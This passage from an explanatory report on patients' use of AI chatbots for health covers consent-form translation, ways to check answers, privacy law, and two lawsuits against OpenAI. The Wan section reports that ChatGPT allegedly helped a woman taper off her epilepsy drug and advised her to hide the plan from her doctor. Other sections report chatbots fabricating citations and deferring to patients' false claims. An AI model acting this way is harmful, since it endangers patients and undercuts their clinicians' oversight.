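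There is less research on consent forms themselves. In *Comparative Evaluation of Gemini 3.0- and ChatGPT 5.0-Generated … Consent Forms*, Das, Shetti and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini and ChatGPT to write forms for five eye operations in Hindi and Kannada, a language of southern India. Two eye specialists per language scored the forms out of 10. The chatbots did about equally well in Hindi (7.85 for Gemini and 8.00 for ChatGPT). In Kannada, Gemini averaged 8.8 and ChatGPT 7.7. ChatGPT's Kannada forms often mistranslated common eye terms or spelled out English words in Kannada letters.

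Das and colleagues report that both Kannada raters scored Gemini significantly higher than the other chatbot. The second rater's published scores don't support this, because a standard paired test gives a P value of about 0.24. That rater also gave Gemini's cataract form 5 out of 10, while the first gave it 8.5. The chatbots wrote these forms from scratch, so the scores don't show how faithfully either chatbot would translate an existing form.

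None of these studies measured how often a current LLM makes a serious error in a full-length consent form, and longer texts are more likely to contain one. Suppose a chatbot seriously mistranslates one sentence in 500, and errors are independent. A 75-word discharge instruction with four sentences would have a 0.8% chance of containing at least one serious error. A 7,500-word consent form with 375 sentences would have a chance of 1 − (499/500)³⁷⁵, or about 53%.

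### Errors that can change a decision

Many translation errors, such as a missing article or a clumsy phrase, are harmless. The errors in the invented examples below could change what a patient agrees to or does.

| Error | Original | What the translation means | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost negation | Do not stop the tablets suddenly. | Stop the tablets suddenly. | The patient does the opposite of what is safe |
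| Wrong number or dose | Take 0.5 mg a day. | Take 5 mg a day. | The patient takes ten times the dose |
| Softened risk | Some people died of liver failure. | Some people had liver trouble. | The patient agrees without knowing that the drug can kill |
| "May" becomes "will" | The drug may shrink the tumour. | The drug will shrink the tumour. | A possible benefit looks like a promise |
| Untranslated term | You may receive a placebo. | You may receive a "placebo" (in English). | The patient doesn't realise that the treatment may be inactive |

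An untranslated word is the easiest of these errors to notice, but the others can appear in fluent sentences. A number can be wrong even when the software has copied it exactly. In English, "1,500 mg" means one and a half thousand milligrams, but many languages use a comma as the decimal mark, so their speakers may read it as one and a half milligrams.

A translation can also leave out a risk, so the checklist for simplified forms applies here too. Someone who reads both languages has to fill in the checklist from the original form.

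### What back-translation catches and misses

One common check is back-translation, in which a second translator or program turns the translation back into the original language without seeing the original. Someone then compares the two versions. Take this invented sentence from a drug trial:

"Take the study drug once a day, and do not take it with aspirin, because the combination may cause severe bleeding."

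A correct Spanish version would be: "Tome el medicamento del estudio una vez al día y no lo tome con aspirina, porque la combinación puede causar una hemorragia grave." Translated back, "grave" might come out as "serious" rather than "severe", a difference that doesn't matter. Here are two faulty versions:

| Faulty Spanish | What a Spanish reader may understand | Likely back-translation | Caught? |
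|---|---|---|---|
| …una vez al día y **tómelo** con aspirina… | …once a day, and **take it** with aspirin… | …once a day, and take it with aspirin… | Yes |
| …**once** al día y no lo tome con aspirina… | …**eleven** a day, and do not take it with aspirin… | …once a day, and do not take it with aspirin… | No |

In the first version, the translation omits the word "not". The back-translation repeats the mistake in English, where anyone comparing it with the original can see it.

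In the second, the software has left the English word "once" untranslated, but "once" is Spanish for eleven. An LLM translating back into English may produce "once a day", which is a far more likely instruction than "eleven a day". The English then looks correct even though the dangerous Spanish is unchanged. A Spanish speaker reading the Spanish would probably spot the problem immediately.

Back-translation in the same chatbot conversation is an especially weak test, because the model still has the original in its input and may copy it. A new conversation or a different program is better. The larger problem is that a patient who can't read English can't compare two English texts, so back-translation is more useful to staff or a bilingual relative. Patients on their own can still check that drug names, dates and numbers match the original.

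### Comparing the options

A translator works with written text, and an interpreter works with speech. A certified translation comes with a signed statement that it is accurate and complete.

| | Accuracy | Cost | Speed | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified translation | Usually high, but not free of errors | About $1,500 for a typical trial form | Often several days | The translator or company that signed the statement |
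| Qualified interpreter | Can clear up misunderstandings during the conversation, but leaves no text to take home | Free to the patient in US healthcare that receives federal funds | Depends on availability | The interpreter and the healthcare provider |
| Machine translation checked by a professional | Close to professional translation in most languages tested | Less working time than translating from scratch | Less than half the working time on average | The reviewer and the organisation that issues the text |
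| Chatbot alone | Varies widely by language, and errors are hard to notice | Free or nearly free | Minutes | Nobody has checked the text |

Brewster and colleagues provide most of the evidence for having professionals correct machine translations. Professionals took an average of 7.1 minutes to correct a ChatGPT translation and 16.8 minutes to translate the same kind of text themselves. At those rates, a 7,500-word consent form would take about 12 hours instead of 28. Raters preferred the corrected translations 46.5% of the time and the fully professional ones 28.4% of the time.

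The time saved by correcting a ChatGPT translation depends on the quality of the draft. Correcting the Armenian drafts took 11.2 minutes, nearly as long as translating from scratch (13.0 minutes). Correcting the Somali drafts took 3.9 minutes instead of 21.0, but linguists rated the corrected versions lower for accuracy and fluency than the professional translations. The reviewers may have left too much of the drafts unchanged. A human check helps only if the reviewer has enough time and skill to find the errors.

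Software can also interpret speech. Mass General Brigham's *Lost in Translation* describes a study in which Spanish-speaking surgical patients watched simulated appointments with AI interpretation and with human interpreters on video. They valued the AI's speed and privacy for routine matters but preferred a person for complex or emotional conversations, and a consent discussion is often both. Patients also complained of delays and interruptions with video interpreters, and wanted to choose between AI and a human interpreter themselves.

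### What the law requires

In the United States, the main rule comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in healthcare that receives federal funds. The version in force on 20 July 2026, in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, requires providers to take reasonable steps to give these patients meaningful access to care. Any language help they need for this must be free, accurate and timely. Providers may use machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review it in any of three situations:

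- the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care
- accuracy is essential
- the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language

A consent form will nearly always meet at least one of these conditions.

Providers can't make patients bring or pay for their own interpreter. They can have a child interpret only in an emergency, until a qualified interpreter arrives. An adult accompanying the patient can interpret under the same conditions, or when the patient requests it in private with a qualified interpreter present and the arrangement is appropriate. Patients can decline language help. The rule covers what providers do, so it doesn't stop a patient from putting a form into a chatbot at home.

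*AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a December 2024 letter in which the US health department said that a translator may check a machine translation afterwards if an emergency makes an earlier check unfeasible, but must do so as soon as practicable. The department also said that patients should be warned that machine-translated documents may contain errors.

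Two recent changes left the translation rule in place. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the gender identity provisions of the Section 1557 regulations. The health department, HHS, confirmed in June 2026 that it would still enforce the protections against national origin discrimination, which cover language. In July, HHS (2026) ended liability under a different civil rights law, Title VI, for policies that unintentionally harm a group. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers, notes that this change applies only to the Title VI regulations. The change may still leave patients with fewer ways to challenge a policy that harms them.

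A stricter California bill, AB 1242, would have excluded AI without human review from the definition of a qualified translator, but a committee shelved it on 13 August 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1242* (2025).

Clinical trials have additional rules. Velez and colleagues reported in 2023 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a consent document in a language the patient understands. The FDA also recommends that ethics boards make sure a qualified translator prepares and certifies each translation. Translated, a company that sells translations, says in *Patient Consent Form Translation* that ethics boards typically ask for a certificate of accuracy.

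If a patient unexpectedly qualifies for a trial that has no consent form in their language, US rules allow them to join using a "short form", a general document in their language stating that someone has explained the required information orally. A witness must be present for the explanation. The FDA still expects a full translation of the study's own form to follow promptly.

Britain has guidance on translating consent forms for clinical trials, but the London researchers report that there is none for routine cancer treatment. Doctors usually rely on an interpreter and an English form. With this combination, about two-thirds of participants in their study misunderstood the aim of treatment. Many British health organisations also offer translations of their web pages through Recite Me, an accessibility tool that uses Google Translate, and often no one checks the translations.

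### When an unchecked translation is reasonable

Before an appointment, a patient can reasonably use an unchecked translation to learn which operation or study a form describes, mark passages that seem worrying and prepare questions. The translation can also serve as a reminder after an interpreter has gone through the form. The case for using one is stronger in languages such as Spanish, in which LLMs have done well in several tests, than in languages such as Somali and Armenian, in which even the general meaning may be unreliable.

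Patients should not rely on a chatbot's translation of a consent form when deciding whether to sign. Unless a person checks the translation, nobody knows whether it gives the same risks, doses and alternatives as the original. The patient should tell the clinic which language they read best, ask for a translated form and a qualified interpreter, and mention any machine translation they have already read. If no translated form exists, the interpreter can read the original aloud in the patient's language while the clinician answers questions.

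Before signing, the patient can explain in their own words what the treatment is for, what could go seriously wrong and what would happen without it. The interpreter translates this for the clinician, who can correct mistakes. In the London study, a question such as "Will this cure me?" would have revealed the most common misunderstanding, whichever translation the person had read.

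## Checking an answer and discussing it with a clinician

A patient can check a chatbot's explanation of a test report or consent form against the original document. There is often no such document for an answer about a symptom, disease or medicine, so the patient has to check it against something else.

### How often people check

*Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 297 adults from an online research panel. Sixty-three had used chatbots for health information in the past year. Of these, 12 had cross-checked what they read and 30 had followed the advice, so at least 18 followed a chatbot's advice without cross-checking it. Search engine users were more likely both to cross-check (144 of 291) and to follow the advice (184 of 291).

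Yun and Bickmore describe chatbot users as more cautious than search engine users, which fits their lower rate of following advice but not their lower rate of checking it. Some of the advice concerned diet or exercise, where a mistake usually matters less. None of the 16 descriptions of how people checked a chatbot's answer mentioned a health professional, while 40 of the 132 descriptions for search engines did.

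The sample of chatbot users was small and is now old, but newer surveys also suggest that many people skip this step. TechTarget's *Can docs integrate AI chatbots into the patient-provider relationship?* cites an August 2026 survey of 1,250 insured adults, in which 15% had acted on AI medical advice without first consulting a doctor. It also cites KFF's finding that 42% of people who use AI for health information don't follow up with a professional. Gallup found that only 4% of users strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information, so blind trust probably doesn't explain why people skip this step.

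### What each check can catch

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Open the cited source | An invented reference, or a real one that doesn't support the claim | Important facts that the chatbot left out |
| Ask again in neutral words, in a new conversation | An answer that depended on the wording of the question | A mistake the model makes however the patient asks |
| Ask what would make the answer wrong | A symptom, test result or medicine the patient hadn't mentioned | A mistake in the medical facts themselves |
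| Compare with a disease organisation's page | Outdated or garbled facts about the disease | Anything specific to the patient |
| Ask a professional | Errors that only an examination, the full record or clinical experience would reveal | Little-known facts about a rare disease |

### Opening the cited source

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a reference: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the reader's situation. Suppose a chatbot tells a 70-year-old with kidney disease that ibuprofen is safe for back pain, and cites a hospital's website. The page may not exist, or it may discuss only paracetamol. Or it may recommend ibuprofen for most adults but warn people with kidney disease against it further down.

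Fabricated references are still common in some chatbots. In early 2026, five researchers each asked ChatGPT-5 for references on 70 recommendations about bones and joints (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, 2026). Of the 2,736 references they received, they classed 195 (7.1%) as fabricated. That count includes any real studies missing from PubMed, the main index of medical papers, so the true rate may be lower.

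Only 49.3% of ChatGPT-5's references were correct in every detail. A wrong page number does little harm if the reader can still find the paper. But ChatGPT-5 also merged the titles of similar studies, which makes it harder to tell which study a reference is for.

The rate of fabricated references varies greatly between chatbots and topics. In *Trust, truth and transparency*, which used patients' questions about surgery, five of nine chatbots fabricated none of their references, while Grok 3 fabricated 34%. Some of the fabricated references were web addresses that appeared to belong to the Mayo Clinic, a well-known US hospital group. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, which covered intensive care for brain injuries and illnesses, reported rates of 27% for a GPT model and 50% for Grok.

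A chatbot can also produce few fabricated references because it cites very little. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, Claude gave no specific references for 70% of questions about this skin condition. ChatGPT-5.2 always gave references, but between 18.2% and 50.0% of them were fabricated.

Many of the sources chatbots cite are respectable. *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026) examined 615 sources that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro cited in answers to 100 consumer health questions, and more than 75% came from established institutions. The researchers counted Wikipedia as an established institution, but ChatGPT-5 was marked down in the surgical study for relying on it.

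A chatbot may cite a real source that doesn't fully support its claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sections of four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told them to back every claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. For the best models, this figure was 72–78%. Most of the remaining quotations supported part of the claim, for example by confirming a recommendation but not the age group it applied to.

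A claim can be true even if the quotation given for it is incomplete. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. Another LLM judged the support. The models also had good guidelines to work from, so the results may be worse when a chatbot has to find its own sources.

A patient can ask the chatbot for the exact sentence that supports a claim and search for it on the source page. If the sentence is there, the patient can then compare every part of the claim with it, especially the numbers and the kind of patient described.

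### Asking again and looking for contrary evidence

A leading question such as "Magnesium cures migraine, doesn't it?" invites a chatbot to agree. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) tests models with messages that assert a false medical claim, sometimes citing an invented journal article, and ask for confirmation. A patient who has just read a misleading article could easily write something similar. Patients can check whether the answer depended on the wording by starting a new conversation and asking a neutral question, such as "What does research show about magnesium for migraine?"

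A chatbot may give the same answer each time it is asked a question and still be wrong. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) asked a small open model, Qwen3-8B, medical exam questions eight times each. On 746 questions it gave the same answer every time, and 100 of those answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a much harder set, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Larger models make fewer mistakes but can repeat them just as consistently.

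The researchers then showed the model documents that might contradict its unanimous answers and told it to play devil's advocate. Depending on the test, the model changed 14.0–26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3–5.5% of its right ones.

Even so, a changed answer isn't necessarily a correction. If the model changed 20% of the 100 wrong answers and 4% of the 646 right ones, that would be 20 wrong answers and about 26 right ones.

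Asking "Which symptom, test result or medicine would make this answer wrong?" is therefore more useful than asking "Are you sure?", because it asks for a fact the patient can check. If the chatbot says an underactive thyroid could also explain tiredness, the patient can find out whether a doctor has tested for it.

Patients can check facts about a disease on the website of a disease organisation, preferably one that names its medical reviewers and dates its pages. Finding the site through a search engine or the clinic is safer than following a chatbot's link. If the chatbot took its answer from the same page, a match shows only that it copied the page correctly.

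### Why agreement between two chatbots is weak evidence

Suppose two chatbots each get 10% of questions wrong, and each question has three equally likely wrong answers. If their errors were independent, both would be right 81% of the time and would give the same wrong answer about 0.3% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3), so about 1 in 240 of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. If they always made the same mistakes, 1 in 10 would be wrong, and asking the second chatbot would not help.

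Developers train different chatbots on much of the same text, so an error that is common in that text can end up in all of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time, but the models matched more often. Two closely related Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models.

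Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026), in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, saw the same pattern in five chatbots that answered 100 questions in English and Turkish, with 97.7% of answers correct. Five questions were answered incorrectly more than once, and the incorrect answers to each question were all the same.

One of the five questions, which a family might ask, is about a woman whose mother carries Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. From her family history alone, the woman has a one-in-two chance of being a carrier, but she also has three unaffected sons. The chance that all three would be unaffected is one in eight (½ × ½ × ½) if she is a carrier and close to certain if she is not. Her chance of being a carrier is therefore (½ × ⅛) ÷ (½ × ⅛ + ½), or one in nine. Half of the ten answers gave the same wrong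 figure, so a family that consulted two chatbots could have received the same wrong answer from both.

Five questions are too few to show how often this happens. A second chatbot catches some errors. In *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions*, Gemini and Claude tended to fail on different questions. Disagreement between chatbots shows that at least one answer needs checking.

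### Why patients don't tell their doctor

In February 2026 the appointment-booking company Zocdoc surveyed 1,186 patients and 1,000 US healthcare providers, according to HealthExec. It found that 23% of patients had hidden their use of AI from a doctor and another 24% would. TechTarget reports that patients feared the doctor would judge them (39%), disapprove (38%) or dismiss them (31%). Yet 78% of the providers wanted patients to tell them about their AI use.

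Many others don't mention it. Phreesia, a company that sells patient-intake software, found that 48% of people who use AI for health don't tell their doctor what the chatbot said. Blease and colleagues surveyed rare-disease patients and parents and found that 78.3% had not discussed AI information with a clinician.

The figure was even higher in the Polish survey *Generative AI use before medical visits*, where 428 of the 519 people who had used AI before a visit answered "no" when asked whether they had told a physician. The researchers warn that this isn't a true rate of non-disclosure, because they didn't confirm that everyone went on to see a doctor. In the whole sample, 71.8% thought doctors should ask about AI use, so some patients and doctors may each be waiting for the other to raise the subject.

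### What doctors do when patients tell them

Douglas Spotts, a family doctor whom TechTarget interviewed, first asks patients what they want to discuss. He then asks what they have seen online and heard from influencers or AI, and makes clear that looking things up is fine.

*What Patients Are Really Looking for When They Turn to AI* (Sim, 2026) describes one of the harder conversations. A patient of the urologist Ashwin Ramaswamy, who led the ChatGPT Health triage study, was due to have surgery for large bladder stones and an enlarged prostate. After researching his condition with AI, the patient wanted to discuss a procedure that blocks the prostate's blood supply but would have left some of his problems untreated. Ramaswamy now tries to anticipate such questions and raise the alternatives himself.

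Doctors disagree about the overall effect. Among the 393 physicians in *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient*, 56.2% thought AI tools empower patients to make decisions, while 40.5% thought the tools improve the relationship between doctor and patient and 29.2% disagreed. These are doctors' opinions and recollections, so recordings of consultations would show more reliably how doctors respond.

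### Being heard, and the cost in trust and time

Some patients turn to chatbots because a clinician didn't take them seriously. PBS reports that about two in ten recent users of AI for health had felt ignored or dismissed by a provider. Philosophers use the term "epistemic injustice" for wronging someone as a source of knowledge, for example by believing them less because of prejudice. A doctor who attributes a woman's chest pain to anxiety because she is young and female may be doing this. The term also covers people who struggle to understand or explain an experience because they lack the concepts for it.

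A chatbot can supply medical terms that a patient doesn't know and help them write a dated record of their symptoms, which is harder to dismiss than "I'm always in pain". It can also help them ask why a doctor has ruled out a particular disease.

However, a doctor may trust a patient's account even less after learning that a chatbot helped write it. A chatbot's agreement is also weak evidence for the account, because Manoranjan and colleagues found that chatbots tend to defer to patients.

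One argument that chatbots strain the doctor-patient relationship is that they take up appointment time. Five minutes spent discussing an unsuitable procedure is a third of a 15-minute appointment. Chatbots can also create worry that the doctor then has to address. Ramaswamy had another patient who was waiting for biopsy results on a bladder mass. He said that asking AI about it would have meant "a three-day anxiety fest", because no chatbot could know the result. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 47% of Americans worried about AI's effect on doctor-patient relationships.

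Doctors can also gain trust from these conversations. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* reports that patients judged chatbots' answers against their physicians' explanations, trusting the chatbot more when the two matched and less when they conflicted.

None of this evidence measures whether chatbots lengthen appointments or help dismissed patients get a diagnosis sooner. The effect probably depends on what the patient brings. A doctor can quickly use a list of dated symptoms and a clear question, but reading a 20-page transcript supporting one diagnosis would take up most of the visit.

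### A one-page summary for the appointment

This example uses the man with burning pain from the discussion of rare diseases, with some invented details added:

| Part | What he writes |
|---|---|
| Symptoms, with dates | Burning pain in hands and feet since 2001 (age 9), worse with fever. Have never sweated much. |
| Tests done | Protein in urine, 2023. Blood sugar normal, March 2026. Vitamin B12 normal, March 2026. Copies attached. |
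| Medicines | Paracetamol when the pain is bad. No known allergies. |
| Chatbot's suggestion and source | Fabry disease. I checked a Fabry patient organisation's page on 2 December 2026. It lists burning pain, reduced sweating and kidney problems. |
| My two questions | 1. Would a blood test for Fabry disease make sense for me? 2. If not, what else could explain both the pain and the protein in my urine? |

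Patients should give the doctor the facts before the chatbot's suggestion, because the suggestion can sway the doctor. In a randomised trial that Wang and colleagues cite, doctors' diagnostic accuracy fell by 14 percentage points when they saw wrong suggestions from an LLM. Patients should also cite a source they have opened, because a doctor can't do much with a claim whose only source is ChatGPT.

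A patient can raise the subject by saying, "I looked this up with a chatbot and I'd like to know whether it applies to me." If the doctor thinks the suggestion is unlikely, the patient can reasonably ask which finding counts against it and what would make the doctor reconsider. A patient who gets no clear answer can ask for a second opinion.

### Decisions that should not rest on a chatbot alone

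A patient should not do any of the following on a chatbot's advice alone:

- stop a prescribed medicine or change its dose
- stay at home with symptoms that could be an emergency
- refuse or postpone treatment for a serious illness
- sign a consent form
- have surgery or make a decision about pregnancy because of a genetic result

Changing a medicine needs particular care because a patient can do it at home without anyone noticing. Naheed Ali, a physician whom Tanatarova interviewed, advises against using AI to change, stop or double a medicine without speaking to a pharmacist or doctor. Tanatarova also reports that in October 2026 a Seattle family sued OpenAI over the death of a woman with epilepsy who had tapered off her medication.

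Stopping a medicine can be dangerous because the illness may return or because the body may have adapted to the medicine. Long-term steroid tablets, for example, cause the adrenal glands to make less cortisol, a hormone the body needs to cope with illness and injury. The glands can take months to recover.

| Medicine | What can happen after stopping suddenly |
|---|---|
| Epilepsy medicines | More frequent or prolonged seizures, which can be fatal |
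| Benzodiazepines such as diazepam, after long use | Severe anxiety and seizures |
| Beta blockers, in people with heart disease | Chest pain or a heart attack |
| Steroid tablets, after long use | Dangerously low blood pressure and collapse |
| Blood thinners | A blood clot or stroke |

Doctors often reduce such medicines gradually, at a speed that depends on the drug, the dose, how long the patient has taken it and why. A chatbot may give a schedule that is safe for most people but too fast for this patient. Some of these effects take more than a few days to appear, so feeling well at first doesn't show that stopping was safe. Patients who feel well while still taking the medicine shouldn't treat that as a reason to stop, since the medicine may be working.

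A chatbot can still help a patient prepare a question, such as "Could this tablet be making me dizzy, and is there an alternative?" A pharmacist can often answer such a question the same day. Anyone who develops a swollen face or has trouble breathing after taking a medicine should call an ambulance immediately.

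## Sharing medical records, and legal responsibility for harm

A chatbot can give a more specific answer when it has the patient's medical record, but sharing the record gives a technology company a copy. In a Pew survey that Tanatarova cites, 51% of Americans worried about the privacy and security of their data when healthcare uses AI.

### What happens to a pasted record

When a patient pastes a test report into a consumer chatbot, the text goes to the developer's servers, which usually store it with the rest of the conversation. The model doesn't change unless the developer later trains it on the conversation. The developer can delete a stored conversation far more easily than it can remove what a model has learned from one. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce a real person's name, email address and phone number from its training text.

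Some chatbots also keep notes about the user outside the conversation. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit against OpenAI, describes an April 2025 update that let ChatGPT build such "memories" automatically from past chats. A patient who deletes a conversation may therefore need to delete the memory separately.

Staff or contractors may read some conversations, for example to investigate misuse or rate answers. In 2025 Google warned Gemini users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. It kept reviewed conversations for up to three years, even if the user deleted them.

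Whether a chatbot company trains on a user's conversations depends on the product and the user's settings. In 2025 OpenAI trained on ordinary consumer conversations unless the user switched this off. Anthropic asked users to choose, and kept data for up to five years if they agreed to training or a standard 30 days if they didn't.

Companies made stronger promises about their health products. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said it would not train its main models on conversations there. Anthropic said the same month that it would not train on health data that people connected to Claude. OpenAI's promise covered only the separate ChatGPT Health space, but the newer Health in ChatGPT can use connected records in any conversation. Before connecting a record, patients should check whether the current promise covers the whole conversation or only the record, and how long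 the company keeps deleted data.

A court can override a company's deletion policy. In May 2025 a US court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI no longer had to do this for new conversations after that September. The court later ordered it to give the news organisations' lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Many legal systems limit a court's access to what patients tell their doctors, but conversations with a consumer chatbot generally have no such protection.

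### Which privacy laws apply

The main US health-privacy law, HIPAA, covers health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle patient information for them. Its protection depends on who holds the record, so the same blood test result can be protected in one place but not in another.

| Where the record is | Does HIPAA usually apply? |
|---|---|
| The hospital's own system | Yes |
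| A chatbot that a company runs for the hospital | Yes, and the company must sign a contract to protect the data |
| A consumer chatbot into which the patient pasted a copy | No |
| A consumer app that fetched the record at the patient's request | No, once the app has the copy |

Other US laws cover some of what HIPAA does not. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises. Its Health Breach Notification Rule also requires many health apps outside HIPAA to tell users if someone obtains their data without permission, including when the app itself shares the data without their consent. The FTC first enforced this rule in 2023, against GoodRx, a prescription-discount company that had shared users' health information with advertisers. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million.

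Some states go further, so a patient's rights can depend on where they live. Washington's My Health My Data Act, for example, requires a company to get consent before it collects health data beyond what it needs to provide the service. It also lets people demand that a company delete their data, and sue over violations.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects health and genetic data no matter who holds them. It also applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people there. A company needs a specific legal ground to use such data, and for a consumer chatbot this will often be the patient's explicit consent. The patient can withdraw consent, obtain a copy of the data and ask the company to erase them. However, the company can keep some data, such as data needed for a legal claim, and erasure is technically difficult once a model has been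 trained on the data.

### Why removing a name may not hide a rare-disease patient

If a disease affects one person in a million, a region of 3 million people has about three patients. Suppose someone also knows one patient's sex and which of eight age groups the patient is in. There are 16 combinations of sex and age group. If patients are spread evenly among them, there is about an 88% chance, or (15/16)², that neither of the other two patients shares this one's combination. By contrast, a disease that affects one person in 20 would have 150,000 patients in the region, an average of more than 9,000 per combination.

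A unique record still has to be linked to a name, but families affected by rare diseases often publish the details that make this easy. A parent looking for other families or money for treatment may have given the child's name, age, town and diagnosis on a fundraising page or in a local newspaper. Anyone who finds those details can match them to the supposedly anonymous record.

Even official standards for anonymous data may not prevent this. An organisation can meet HIPAA's standard by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, full dates and most geographic details smaller than a state, as long as it doesn't know that the remaining information could identify someone. The diagnosis, sex, state and age in years can stay. Kansas has about 3 million people, so a record of a rare diagnosis there could meet the standard and still fit only one person.

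Removing names, addresses, birth dates and hospital numbers still makes a leaked conversation harder to trace. It does less to hide the patient from the chatbot company, which may have their email address and payment details. Patients can also replace dates with ages and paste only the relevant part of a report. They can't safely leave out everything that identifies them, since a chatbot may need their age, sex and medicines to give good advice.

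### Genetic data and relatives

A genetic report also contains information about relatives who never agreed to share it. Someone who carries the HEXA variant linked to Tay–Sachs disease almost certainly inherited it from a parent, and each full sibling has about a one-in-two chance of carrying it too.

A raw DNA file reveals far more than a report on one gene. In 2018 California police identified the Golden State Killer, a serial murderer, after matching crime-scene DNA to distant relatives' profiles on a genealogy website. A chatbot doesn't need the whole file to explain one variant, so the patient can paste only the line that describes it.

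US law bars health insurers and most employers from using genetic information against people, but the federal ban doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. A leak could therefore hurt a healthy relative financially.

### Winters v. OpenAI

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT's advice contributed to a nearly fatal pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block arteries in the lungs.

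Winters had been ill since 2022 and felt doctors largely dismissed his symptoms. In June 2024 he began using ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-4o. That October he asked about numbness in his thigh, and ChatGPT told him when to seek care and advised him to consult a professional. His lawyers say such advice became rarer the longer he used it. He uploaded X-rays and laboratory results, and ChatGPT allegedly diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. It also wrote him a recovery plan.

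According to Tech Justice Law, which represents Winters, ChatGPT advised him to stay in a recliner and limit his movement. It also suggested that his dizzy spells would not be serious until he had at least eight to ten more. When he mentioned tenderness in his groin on 13 July 2025, ChatGPT replied that this was "not something dangerous". Hours later he called an ambulance with palpitations and shortness of breath, and doctors found clots in both lungs. They reportedly said immobility had probably caused the embolism.

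If this account is accurate, the advice did harm by raising his risk of a clot and then discouraging him from seeking help. The alleged reply about his groin is also a clear case of undertriage, because pain there can be a sign of a clot in the leg. But the lawyers chose which messages to quote, and those messages may read differently in the full conversations.

### Wan v. OpenAI

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer at Amazon in Seattle, had had epilepsy since she was 14. Colliander (2026) reports in *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* that the drug lamotrigine had reduced her seizures to a few a month. In November 2025 she learned she would lose her job, and she feared the drug was affecting her speech and would hurt her in job interviews.

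Her parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 27 October 2026. They allege that GPT-4o gave her a plan to reduce her daily dose from 400 mg to zero in about 25 days, starting on 16 January, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). ChatGPT allegedly advised her not to mention the plan at a doctor's appointment on 29 January. She declined a blood test that would have shown her lamotrigine level, and the chatbot praised her for it.

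WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026) adds that ChatGPT allegedly sped up the reductions and described her seizures and other symptoms as part of recovery. *The New York Times* examined more than 270,000 messages between her and ChatGPT and counted at least 158 occasions when she raised concerns. ChatGPT sometimes told her to talk to her doctors, but usually did not.

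Wan died on or about 12 February. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). Her lamotrigine level after death was 0.64 micrograms per millilitre, about a fifth of the lower end of the laboratory's range (3 to 14).

The low level supports the claim that she had nearly stopped the drug, but it doesn't prove that stopping caused her death, because SUDEP can also occur in people who take their medicine. The length of the original plan doesn't show that it was dangerous either. The plan was to taper over 25 days, and EconoTimes notes that the drug's US label recommends at least two weeks. The more serious allegations are that ChatGPT helped her give up an effective drug without her doctor's knowledge and explained away signs that her seizures were returning. Her epilepsy specialist told *The New York Times* that it would have been malpractice for him to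 take her off a drug that was clearly working.

### What the families have to prove

Both lawsuits treat ChatGPT as a defective product. Winters's first four claims, under product liability and negligence law, are that OpenAI designed GPT-4o unsafely and failed to warn users adequately. He also accuses Altman personally of rushing its safety testing. Colliander reports that Wan's parents make the related argument that OpenAI's own rules for its models firmly forbid reproducing copyrighted text but treat the limit on medical advice as a default that a user can override in conversation.

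Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* puts the less familiar claim, that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence, at the centre of the Wan case. In California, breaking a safety law can create a presumption of negligence if the violation caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent, to a person it was meant to protect. OpenAI would then have to show that it had taken reasonable care.

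It isn't clear that software, or the company behind it, can practise medicine in the legal sense. One could argue that a chatbot provides information, as a medical textbook does, and that the reader decides what to do with it. The Wan family's lawyer replies that ChatGPT diagnosed Wan, wrote a dose-by-dose schedule and adjusted it when she had seizures, which a textbook can't do. Even if the families lose this argument, they could still win on product liability.

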